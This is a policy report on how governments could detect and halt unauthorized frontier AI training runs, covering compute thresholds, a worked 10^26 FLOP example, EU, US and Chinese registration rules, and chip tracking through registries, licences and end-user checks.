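# How Regulators Could Detect and Stop Unauthorized Frontier AI Training

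## What an unauthorized training run is and what an enforcer must do

The most capable artificial intelligence models are produced by very large computations called training runs. Proposals to limit such models therefore often have governments forbid runs above a certain size or allow them only under licence. Such a rule needs an enforcer who can find a forbidden run, prove what it is and halt it, preferably before it ends. As of December 2026, no single agency can do all of this, though export control offices, internet regulators and the EU's AI authorities can each do part of it.

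### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, computers repeatedly feed the model text or other data, measure how far its output is from the target and adjust the weights slightly. A training run is the computation that produces or substantially changes those weights, including later rounds that alter a finished model. Running the finished model to produce answers is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. Much of the enforcer's difficulty arises because the same machines can do both training and inference.

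Those machines are AI chips, processors built for this kind of arithmetic, such as Nvidia's data-center GPUs. A cluster is a large number of these chips connected so that they can work on one job. A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it takes. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.) This total is commonly approximated as six times the number of weights times the number of words or word fragments in the training data. A model with a trillion weights and 17 trillion fragments of text needs about 10^26 FLOP. An official can also estimate the total from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. If the two estimates don't match, the official has a reason to ask questions.

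A compute threshold is the total computation above which a legal duty or ban applies. An unauthorized run is a training run that breaks a ban, a compute limit or a licence requirement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the same definition, and adds that an agreement might also restrict the training data or the algorithm. It treats unauthorized data centers as a separate offence, because an unauthorized run can take place in an authorized data center.

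FLOP is a rough measure of danger, but an outsider can estimate it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says the size of a training run is only sometimes a proxy for risk, and uses it partly because nobody yet knows how to verify safety itself.

### Why enforcement proposals centre on chips

Training also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to see, which leaves computing hardware as the input that a state can control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for focusing on hardware. Frontier models need computing power, and the amount used to train them has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical and therefore detectable. A government can withhold chips from a buyer,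 which it cannot do with a published algorithm. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Few firms make these chips, and one of them, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

The brief adds that private firms other than compute providers already do this sort of checking, since airlines verify passengers and banks verify customers.

The case for tracking chips has weaknesses. A developer can rent capacity in another country, as the Board concedes, and so avoid controls that depend on where chips were shipped. Scher and Thiergart expect small sites to matter because of distributed training, in which separate data centers work on one model. They suggest that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. They still prefer tracking chips to searching for secret buildings, because the supply chain is narrow and covert sites may be hard to spot.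 Their argument is strongest for new chips, because someone would first have to locate the chips that have already been sold and scattered.

### The example run

A single worked case makes the later tools easier to compare. The example run takes 10^26 FLOP and lasts 90 days.

Nvidia lists its H100 chip at just under 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a usual format for training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer gets perhaps 40 percent of that peak, or about 4×10^14 useful FLOP per second. Over the 86,400 seconds of a day one chip does about 3.5×10^19 FLOP. The number of chips follows:

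10^26 ÷ (3.5×10^19 × 90) ≈ 32,000

Each chip draws up to 700 watts, or about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling, so 32,000 chips need about 45 megawatts. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as many chips and a tenth as much power.

Newer chips reduce the number of chips a training run needs more than they reduce its power use. Nvidia's B200, the generation after the H100, is a little over twice as fast in the same arithmetic, but each chip also draws more electricity.

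| Run, over 90 days | H100-class chips | Power | B200-class chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | about 32,000 | about 45 MW | about 14,000 | about 28 MW |
| 10^25 FLOP | about 3,200 | about 4.5 MW | about 1,400 | about 2.8 MW |

These estimates depend heavily on the assumptions. The example run needs 43,000 H100s if the developer gets 30 percent of peak speed, and 26,000 at 50 percent. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which both chips do about twice as fast, could nearly halve the number. The length of the run matters most, because a developer willing to wait a full year needs only about 8,000 H100s and 11 megawatts. A rule that covers only very big sites would therefore miss slow runs. Counting a site's cumulative computation, instead of its size on a given day, would catch them.

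The run also takes about 69 million chip-hours, a useful figure because cloud providers charge by the hour and some bills set their thresholds in dollars. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the AI Kill Switch Act would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earn their operator at least $500 million a year. The example run meets the cost test at any price above about $1.45 per H100-hour. As prices fall, developers can buy more computation before reaching a dollar threshold. A FLOP threshold avoids that problem, but better methods still get more capability out of the same computation.

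Wasil and colleagues put the training compute of the most powerful systems of 2024 at about 10^25 FLOP. Doubling every six months for two more years would bring that to about 1.6×10^26 FLOP, so the example run of 10^26 FLOP is probably near the frontier and no longer beyond it.

### What the law forbids today

As of 1 December 2026, none of the European Union, the United States and China appears to require developers in general to get permission before a large training run. Between them, they have duties to inform, register or report, plus one American licence requirement that comes close to requiring such permission. It is less certain whether any smaller jurisdiction requires it.

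The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold, or of learning that it will, but need not wait for an answer. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* dates the other duties from August 2025. They include technical documentation and, for models with systemic risk, assessing and mitigating the risk. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that keeping a model in-house may not take it out of scope.

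China's filing procedure (*bei'an*) applies before a company offers a generative AI service to the public, so a company can train a model for internal research without filing. In the United States, California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. A federal executive order of June 2026 set up a process for sharing models with the government before release. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* describes this process as voluntary.

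The American licence requirement is an export control, set by an interim final rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that a data center will use them to give "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of its arithmetic. The computing power of data centers that are linked to work as one is added together. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant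 Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also covers remote access for training models that go to such companies.

Twelve million units is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch conversion cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This implies 16,000 units per chip, or 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits, which matches the chip speed in the example run. The licence requirement therefore starts at a cluster roughly one forty-third the size of the example run's. A run of 10^25 FLOP on 750 H100s would take more than a year, and a run of 10^26 FLOP would take more than ten years.

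That is a low threshold, but the permission concerns who gets the computing power. An American laboratory could train the same model on the same chips without asking anyone. An unauthorized run is still a hypothetical offence for most developers, because they can fail to notify or report but do not need a licence to train.

Several proposals in Congress would change this. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, still in committee, would require government authorization to develop advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Rep. Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would license the company instead of the run. The plan is a framework, not yet a bill, and does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Another bill, S. 2938, defines an advanced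 system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to CongressDocket's summary.

### The enforcer's tasks in order

Scher and Thiergart break the problem into three steps: locate the computing hardware, rule out sites too small for a large run, and check that the remaining sites are not carrying one out. A regulator with legal powers also has work to do before the first step and after the last.

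The easiest information to get comes from developers themselves, so an enforcer starts with their declarations of models and planned runs. It can check these against records of who holds which chips, and where, and against what cloud providers know about their customers. If chips or electricity use do not match any declared site, the enforcer has to look for an undeclared one. It then has to enter and inspect sites, and tell a forbidden training run from lawful inference or from a smaller permitted run, which may be the hardest technical step. Inspectors who visit a data center can count its chips, but they can hardly tell from a visit what those chips computed last month. Wasil and colleagues caution that inspectors will probably need chips with activity logs before they can detect an unauthorized run there.

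Once an enforcer has proof of a violation, it needs a lawful order to halt the run, enough control over the power supply, cloud accounts or chips to keep it halted, and penalties large enough to deter other firms. Failure at an early step usually prevents the later ones from working, since an enforcer can't serve an order on a cluster it hasn't found. Failure at a later step is just as possible, and even perfect detection does little good if a court takes four months to act on a three-month training run.

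### Three violators

How well a tool works depends on whom it is up against. Three invented cases cover most of the ground.

The overrunning laboratory is a well-known developer that has a licence for, say, 10^25 FLOP and lets the run grow to 10^26. The authorities know its name, its address and probably its chip count, but its legitimate work can conceal the excess. If the laboratory has 100,000 H100s, the example run uses about a third of their time over 90 days, and the enforcer has to show that this third went into training and not into serving customers. Scher and Thiergart describe the remedy as a kind of accounting, in which a site shows that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

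The unlicensed tenant rents all its chips from one or more cloud providers, perhaps through subsidiaries. It may also split the job so that each part falls below a reporting threshold, a practice known as structuring. The provider can see far more of this activity than the government can. US law on renting out computing capacity is new and unsettled. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had supported a bill to give it authority over such sales, apparently because it believed it needed one.

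The hidden-cluster firm has bought its own chips and declared neither them nor the building. If the cluster is in the enforcer's own country, searches, utility records or disgruntled employees could expose it. If it is abroad, the enforcer may have no right of entry and must rely on the host government or on pressure against the suppliers. The nearest real parallel is a case of alleged smuggling. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts the allegations that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company and major Nvidia customer, helped provide restricted chips to China. Commerce Department agents investigated for months, and the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025, but Commerce did not put the company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it, until 23 November 2026. The allegations do not establish that anyone carried out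 a large training run on those chips, but the case shows how slow enforcement can be, since several of the example runs would have fitted between the handover and the listing.

### How to judge whether a tool is easy to evade

"Evadable" can mean several things, and a verdict on a tool should keep four of them apart.

Coverage is the share of cases that a tool can reach. Customer checks by cloud providers, for example, may work very well against an unlicensed developer who rents computing power, but they don't apply to a firm that uses its own cluster.

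Wasil and colleagues ask for warnings that are both "early" and "reliable", meaning that a violation is very likely to be detected before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. For the example run, early means well within 90 days. Suppose that inspectors visit once a month and that each visit has a 50 percent chance of exposing the run. Three visits then have an 87.5 percent chance (1 − 0.5³) of catching it. A firm with twice the chips finishes in 45 days, faces only one or two visits, and escapes detection between a quarter and half of the time. These figures overstate the inspectors' chances because they treat each visit as independent, and a disguise that works in March will probably work in April. Wasil and colleagues also hope that several imperfect methods will cover one another's gaps, like stacked slices of Swiss cheese, but the methods will do so only where their gaps differ.

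The expense of evading detection matters relative to the cost of the run. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the example run costs about $140 million. A precaution that adds $5 million is unlikely to deter anyone, but one that doubles the cost or adds a year might.

Much of the verification literature, including Scher and Thiergart, assumes that the opponent is a well-resourced state, and many tools look weak by that standard. A start-up that rents chips by the hour has no intelligence service and cannot threaten its staff with prison for talking. Scher and Thiergart list domestic regulation and less capable adversaries as topics for future work, so a tool they rate poorly against a government may still work against a company.

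## Making developers declare their models: China's filing system and other registers

A regulator who wants to know which AI models exist can start by requiring companies to declare them. China has the largest working system for this. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), has accepted filings for more than 1,200 generative AI services, and in practice a company can't open a chatbot to the Chinese public without the CAC's approval. But companies have to file only when they offer a service, not when they train a model. The European Union requires companies to declare models based on how much computation was used to train them. The United States proposed a similar rule in 2024 but never put it into force.

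### How China's rules developed

China's filing system began before its chatbots, with provisions on recommendation algorithms that took effect in March 2022. They cover the software that picks which videos, news stories or products a user sees. Article 24 gives a provider ten working days after launching a service to file its name, the type of algorithm, the field of use, a self-assessment report and the information it plans to publish. The duty applies only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", which roughly means services that could influence what many people think or get them to act together.

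In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, infers from the ten-day period that the drafters intended a simple registration rather than a licence. Bit Wise read the official documents and drew on interviews between April and June 2024 with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process.

Rules on "deep synthesis" followed in late 2022. The term covers software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video, so it overlaps heavily with generative AI. These rules repeated the filing duty and extended it to companies that supply the technology to other businesses. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model once for its consumer app and website and again for its business products.

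The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023. Article 17 repeats the duties to file and carry out a security assessment, and refers to the 2022 provisions for the procedure. The CAC set up a second, much stricter procedure for generative AI alongside the old one, although the text implies that chatbots go through the same light process as video feeds. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that practice had come first and that formal rules might follow.

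Most changes since 2025 add duties for services already inside the system. Labelling rules from September 2025 require visible marks and hidden metadata on AI-generated content, and an October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI ethics and risk assessment, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a review of Chinese AI governance in 2025. Rules on services that imitate human companionship came into force in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin from the law firm 植德律师事务所. That month, the CAC announced filings for seven services that run on mobile phones, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster work on a general AI law.

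In August 2025 China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other departments published draft measures on ethics review. These come closer to regulating training itself because they would cover research and development as well as finished products. Some projects would need a second review by outside experts, including those on human-machine fusion, systems that steer public opinion and highly autonomous decision-making. The draft selects these projects by purpose, so size alone would not subject a very large training run for a general-purpose model to expert review.

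### Algorithm filing, generative AI filing and registration

Chinese companies deal with three procedures whose English names are easy to mix up. Algorithm filing is the original process from 2022, and lawyers describe it as largely a formality. Generative AI filing, which lawyers often call large-model filing, is stricter and involves tests of the model. Registration is a lighter process for an application that only calls a model someone else has already filed.

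A typical chatbot developer needs both kinds of filing. *Cybersecurity 2026* (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a "dual filing" requirement, in which the developer submits the algorithm filing to the central CAC and the generative AI filing to its provincial office. A company that builds a travel assistant on top of a filed model only needs to register the assistant with the local office.

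According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina, models that a company has fine-tuned or runs independently require filing, which is stricter than registration. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. The filing system therefore covers some later changes to a model's weights as well as models built from scratch, provided that the result is used in a public service.

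### What a filing involves

The company first has to decide whether its service counts as public-facing. Chatbots and image generators clearly do, whether people reach them through a website or a programming interface. Products sold only to businesses are less clear, and Bit Wise reports industry anecdotes that officials interpret the rule broadly.

The company usually completes the algorithm filing first, then the generative AI filing. The lawyers disagreed about whether companies start the second filing themselves or wait for the CAC to ask. Either way, the company submits a security self-assessment report, its user agreement, its rules for annotating data (the labels and corrections people add for the model to learn from), a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. None of these documents is specifically a record of training computation, although a self-assessment or an application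 form could contain one.

The company also gives the provincial office test accounts so officials can question the model before the public does. If they dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. Some lawyers said the CAC hires outside bodies to run the tests. Others disagreed among themselves about whether provincial offices run tests themselves or only pass the papers to Beijing, and practice may differ by province.

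The process ends when the CAC accepts the filing and publishes it. A live application must then show the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number, either prominently or on the product's details page. The CAC doesn't publish a list of failures, and one lawyer doubted that a company can formally fail, since it can always revise the model and resubmit. The company and the regulator appear to stay in contact after the launch, much as social media platforms do with the regulator.

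This lets officials try nearly every important public model in the country. A test account shows them how each model behaves, but they can't tell from its answers how many chips trained it, where those chips were or how long the training took.

### The testing standard

Since November 2025, companies have had a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, that supports filing and registration. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) is an English translation of it by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The standard grew out of a February 2024 technical document. AGORA's translation of that document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, shows that providers already had to submit a safety assessment report when they filed.

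The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under violations of "socialist core values", such as incitement to subvert the state, separatism, pornography and false information. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights, including privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive uses such as medicine.

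Before collecting training data, a company must sample each source, such as a website or an open dataset, and reject it if more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, the company samples again and applies the same limit. The assessment then tests the data that passed and the model trained on it.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
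| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items for each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions by hand and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable on both |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
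| Questions the model should answer | 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

A model can thus give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass. A developer can't pass the final test by making the model refuse everything sensitive, because the test includes ordinary questions about China's political system, history and ethnic groups that the model is expected to answer. The developer also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords, which it updates weekly, and refreshes its test questions every month.

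These requirements are demanding on paper. CSET's translators question how far officials can enforce the stricter ones while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

A more basic limit for an enforcer interested in training runs is that none of the standard's 31 risks concerns the amount of computation, so a model's results on the tests in the table don't show whether it was trained with 10^26 FLOP or far less. None of the risks specifically covers dangerous abilities such as helping to build weapons either, whereas the 2024 document at least told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks.

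The standard does make developers keep records that an inspector could use, including records of data sources and of safety work during training. It also requires them to separate their training and inference environments to prevent leaks and improper access. They can do this with software alone, so an inspector visiting the site couldn't necessarily tell which machines do the training.

### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

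By 31 October 2026, providers had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications or functions, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's 20 November announcement, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They added 133 of those filings and 224 of those registrations in September and October.

The number of successful filings in China has grown fast. Bit Wise reports 190 as of August 2024, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports 748 by the end of 2025, and AppInChina reports 988 at the end of June 2026.

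An enforcer can't tell from these figures how many large training runs have taken place. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that the figures don't count models or companies. One developer may file several services, and many of the filed models are probably far too small to matter for a compute limit.

The register also shows little about later changes to models. The CAC's announcement lists only one amendment to an existing filing in two months, when more than 1,100 services were on the register. Developers of leading models retrain them often, so either the amendments cover only a few published details or most retraining does not appear in the public register. An official looking for a training run that substantially changed an existing model would need other records.

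Sources differ on how long filing takes. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that they had cut the average to two months, and that companies there had filed 216 models, the most of any Chinese city or province. GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) attributes the improvement partly to one-to-one guidance for applicants. The consultancy Tech Jack Solutions allows three to six months for a generative AI filing and two to three for a registration. Part of the difference may be whether each figure includes the time a company needs to prepare its documents.

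Even the quickest of these procedures comes too late to stop a training run, because officials need a working model to test. The 90-day example run would normally be over before they opened a test account.

### How the CAC enforces the duty

The CAC mostly enforces filing through campaigns against many online abuses at once. In April 2026 it began a four-month campaign on AI applications. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists seven targets for the opening phase, starting with failure to file and including unsafe training data and poor management of open-source models.

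In July the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps, AI agents and other products during that phase, along with 26,000 accounts and nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展"清朗·整治AI应用乱象"专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026). Global Times' *Chinese internet regulator announces progress in AI rectification campaign* describes the authorities as "removing" all 14,000 products, but the Chinese word, *chuzhi*, can also mean a milder measure. The CAC gave no separate figure for unfiled models, so the total doesn't show how often it catches one.

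App stores and online platforms help enforce the filing requirement. Huawei has added a check of generative AI filings to its app store review. In 2025, Shanghai's internet office had 15 large platforms, including Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, remove unfiled AI products and advertisements for them. By June that year the platforms had taken more than 2,700 AI agents offline, though for several kinds of violation. A company that needs customers has to go through these stores and platforms, where an official or a rival can notice a missing filing number, but a laboratory that uses its model only internally can avoid them.

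The penalties in prominent cases have been mild. In April 2026 the CAC acted against three products from ByteDance, TikTok's owner: the video editor Jianying, the companion app Maoxiang and the image and video generator Jimeng. etnet's *【ＡＩ】內地網信部門查處多款字節AI產品，涉未落實生成合成內容標識要求* reports that officials summoned the company, ordered corrections, issued a warning and had the responsible staff disciplined. The offence was inadequate labelling of AI content, not a failure to file, though Mondaq's review names filing and content as the two main subjects of local penalties.

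The Interim Measures leave most penalties to other laws. Where those laws have no suitable penalty, Article 21 allows officials to issue warnings, public criticism and orders to correct the problem, and to suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. Suspension would hurt a company that relies on its chatbot for income, but would have little effect on one that had trained a model for its own use.

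### Whether filing reaches training

The Interim Measures fairly clearly exempt internal research and training from the filing duty, whatever the size of the run. Article 2 applies the measures to generative AI services for the public in mainland China and excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering the public such a service. law.co.il's *China Begins Regulating Generative AI Services* reads the exemption the same way.

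Bit Wise reports that in May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr counted 305 models in China, of which only about 45 percent had completed the filing. Sixty of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have meant to put them online and so may have been exempt. A missing filing is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing.

The Measures do cover training once a company offers a service. Article 7 requires providers to use lawfully obtained training data and to respect copyright and personal information. Under Article 19, they must tell inspectors on request the source, scale and type of that data and how the algorithm works. Officials can therefore examine how a company trained a model it now offers, but the Measures give them no reason to look while the training is under way.

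Many specialists see the system mainly as a way to control content. The legal scholars Zou and Zhang say the Measures address the risks of public-facing services, especially the safety of information content. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* reaches a similar conclusion about the testing requirements for training data. The 31 risks support this view, as does the choice to have the system run by an internet regulator that deals mainly with online speech.

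Others emphasise the power the procedure gives officials. Matt Sheehan, a researcher on Chinese AI policy, argues that regulators turned registration into something like a licence by withholding acceptance until a model's safety satisfied them. The legal scholar Angela Zhang has reported nearly the opposite, citing lawyers who said many companies now only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Lawyers interviewed by Bit Wise described repeated tests and revisions before approval, which supports Sheehan's account for public chatbots. Sheehan and Zhang may both be right about different services, because China has both an easy procedure and a strict one.

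The reading that the law is about content is more accurate when it comes to detecting training runs, but the leverage is still useful. The CAC knows who the major developers are, whom to contact at each one and what their models can do in public. A company that needs approval for its next product also has a strong reason to answer the CAC's questions, even when no rule requires it to. If China adopted a compute limit, its officials would already have the start of a list of developers.

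That list would help most with the first section's overrunning laboratory, a known developer that exceeds its licence. The unlicensed tenant would appear on it only after launching a product, and the hidden-cluster firm might never appear. Bit Wise also suggests that some companies may respond to the filing rules by selling to businesses or launching abroad first. A duty to declare models before training would close this gap, because it would apply whatever the developer planned to do with the model.

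### The EU's notification duty

The EU's AI Act comes nearer to that. Article 52 gives providers two weeks to notify the European Commission after a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP or after they learn that it will.

The second condition matters more than the first. Developers plan large runs months ahead because they have to reserve chips and electricity, as the Act's preamble also notes. A developer that planned the whole example run would know from the start that it would cross the threshold. If it claimed not to know, it would still face a deadline early in the run. At a steady pace, the run passes 10^25 FLOP on day 9, so the deadline falls on day 23, when about a quarter of the computation is complete.

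The threshold counts cumulative computation, which according to the preamble includes generating synthetic training data and fine-tuning as well as the main training run. A developer therefore can't stay below the threshold simply by splitting the work on one model into stages and counting each separately.

The notification must include information showing that the model has met the threshold. When notifying, a provider may also argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate an undeclared model if it learns of the model another way, such as through an alert from its scientific panel. It can request information and evaluate models, but it first needs a reason to suspect that a model exists.

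Purely internal models are a difficulty here too, because the Act's duties fall on providers who place models on the EU market, and it exempts research and development before that point. But the preamble says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, even where a smaller model would fall under the exception for internal use. A preamble guides how courts read a law but creates no duties. A laboratory that trained a very large model in Europe and offered it to nobody could therefore argue that it need not notify the Commission, and the Commission could cite the preamble in reply.

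### The unfinished US reporting rule

In September 2024 BIS, the US export control office, proposed a rule that would have given it earlier notice than regulators in China or the EU get. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* describes quarterly reports covering a company's plans for the next six months. Companies would have had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any cluster with internal connections above 300 gigabits per second that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second. BIS would then have followed up with questions.

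The cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second was high, equivalent to about 100,000 H100 chips running 16-bit arithmetic. A cluster of that size could complete 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days at the efficiency assumed for the example run. The example run's 32,000 chips fall well below the threshold, so their owner would have had nothing to declare until it planned a run above 10^26 FLOP. If it then kept that run secret, the lack of a cluster report would not have exposed it, because none was required.

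According to Steptoe's *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, the rule rested on President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 and the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information about industries important to national defence. BIS had already used this kind of authority once. The law firm Covington & Burling notes that the bureau had sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified beforehand. Such a survey can reach only developers the government already knows about, whereas the proposed rule would have required every US company above the thresholds to report.

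Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order, including its instruction to collect these reports. FR Tracker, a website that tracks federal rules, still lists the rule as proposed. BIS appears never to have finalized it, and no company is required to report under it.

The three systems would have told an enforcer about the example run at very different times:

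| System | What triggers the duty | When the enforcer would learn of the example run |
|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI filing | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | Probably after day 90, and never if the model stays internal |
| EU notification | Training above 10^25 FLOP, for models within the Act's scope | Around the start if the developer has planned the whole run, and by day 23 otherwise |
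| Proposed US rule | A run above 10^26 FLOP or a cluster able to perform 10^20 operations per second | Up to six months before the start, if the plan goes even slightly above 10^26 FLOP |

### What a declaration gives an inspector

All of these dates depend on the developer being honest. Someone who intends to break a limit can choose not to declare the run, which takes no money or skill. A duty to declare therefore works better on companies with customers, investors and a reputation to protect than on those with the most to hide. Heavier penalties for not declaring would help only if the enforcer had another way to discover the run.

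Declarations are still worth collecting because an inspector can check them against other facts. Suppose a laboratory declares a run of 10^25 FLOP for a model with a trillion weights. The usual formula implies that the run processed about 1.7 trillion tokens (fragments of text). If the laboratory's data records show 17 trillion tokens, and the model went through them all once, the run used about ten times the declared compute.

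China's standard could make such a comparison easier, perhaps unintentionally. An assessor who must check 10 percent of a developer's training data has to know roughly how much there is. Article 19 of the Interim Measures also lets officials ask for the scale of the data. Neither figure shows how many times the model went through the data, and a developer could leave some of the data out. An inspector would therefore want to compare the reported amount with the number of chips and the length of the run.

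A register also makes cases easier to prove. Instead of having to show that a run broke a limit, the enforcer may only need to show that the developer trained a reportable model without reporting it, or signed a false figure. If the figure is false, staff who know the true one also know that their employer has lied to the government, which may make some of them more willing to come forward.

Declarations also help officials narrow their search for unauthorized training. If ten developers have declared their clusters and inspectors have confirmed those declarations, any large group of chips outside those clusters deserves attention. This only works if officials have a separate record of the chips.

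The most useful declaration would come before the run and name the site, the number of chips and the planned dates, which China's filing does not appear to require. An inspector could then check progress against the plan. A licensed run of 10^25 FLOP on the example run's 32,000 chips should take about nine days. If the same job is still running on day 30, the laboratory has probably passed its limit, and the regulator still has two months to stop the 90-day run before it finishes.

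## Keeping track of AI chips: registries and location checks

To check a developer's declaration, officials need their own record of who holds AI chips and where. No government appears to keep a complete one. The United States has done the most to build parts of such a record, but its aim is to keep advanced chips out of China, so nearly all of its tools track exported chips. These tools are much less useful against a company that breaks a training limit at home with chips it bought legally.

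### What a chip registry would record

A chip registry would work much like a vehicle register. Each entry would give a chip's serial number, its owner and the building that houses it. Owners would report every move and resale, and buyers would confirm their purchases. Owners would also report scrapped chips, with some proof of destruction, because otherwise they could claim to have scrapped chips they were still using.

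AI servers commonly hold eight chips each, so the example run's 32,000 chips would fill about 4,000 servers. Registering servers instead of individual chips would mean fewer entries, but officials would lose track of any chip that someone removed and sold separately.

The registry would have to be very accurate. If it listed 5 million chips and were right about 99 percent of them, the other 50,000 would be more than the example run needs. Officials would have to look at where the errors fall. Chips missing in ones and twos from thousands of sites probably mean bad paperwork, but inspectors should visit a buyer who is missing 5,000.

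Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, writes in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS, the US export control office, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Malaysia is considering a law to monitor data centers and their use of high-performance chips, according to Eurasia Review's *The Nvidia Affair*.

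### Sales records, licences and end-user statements

In the meantime, officials have to track chips using records that companies and governments keep for other reasons. Nvidia knows what it has sold and to whom, but its direct customer is often not the company that will run the chips. A chip may first pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller, as Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, the Georgetown research center, explains in Tavenner's (2026) interview, *Should We Track AI Chips?* Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia chips into China, and he attributed the leak to "our customers' customers' customer", according to AP's *Jensen Huang concedes that Nvidia chips have been smuggled*.

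Export licences name the buyer and the quantity. BIS will now receive more licence applications because its November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates, with some exceptions (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

However, a licence only allows a company to ship chips, and the shipment may never happen. Lau and colleagues report that, according to licensing records released in November, the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May, but none had shipped by then. An official who used the licences as a registry would have wrongly recorded enough chips in China for about 27 example runs.

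Exporters also collect end-user statements, in which a buyer declares who will use the goods, where and for what purpose. A dishonest buyer can sign a false one, so BIS sends officials to check some overseas sites and also relies on intelligence, trade data and tips from industry. It has few people for this work. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as "extremely constrained".

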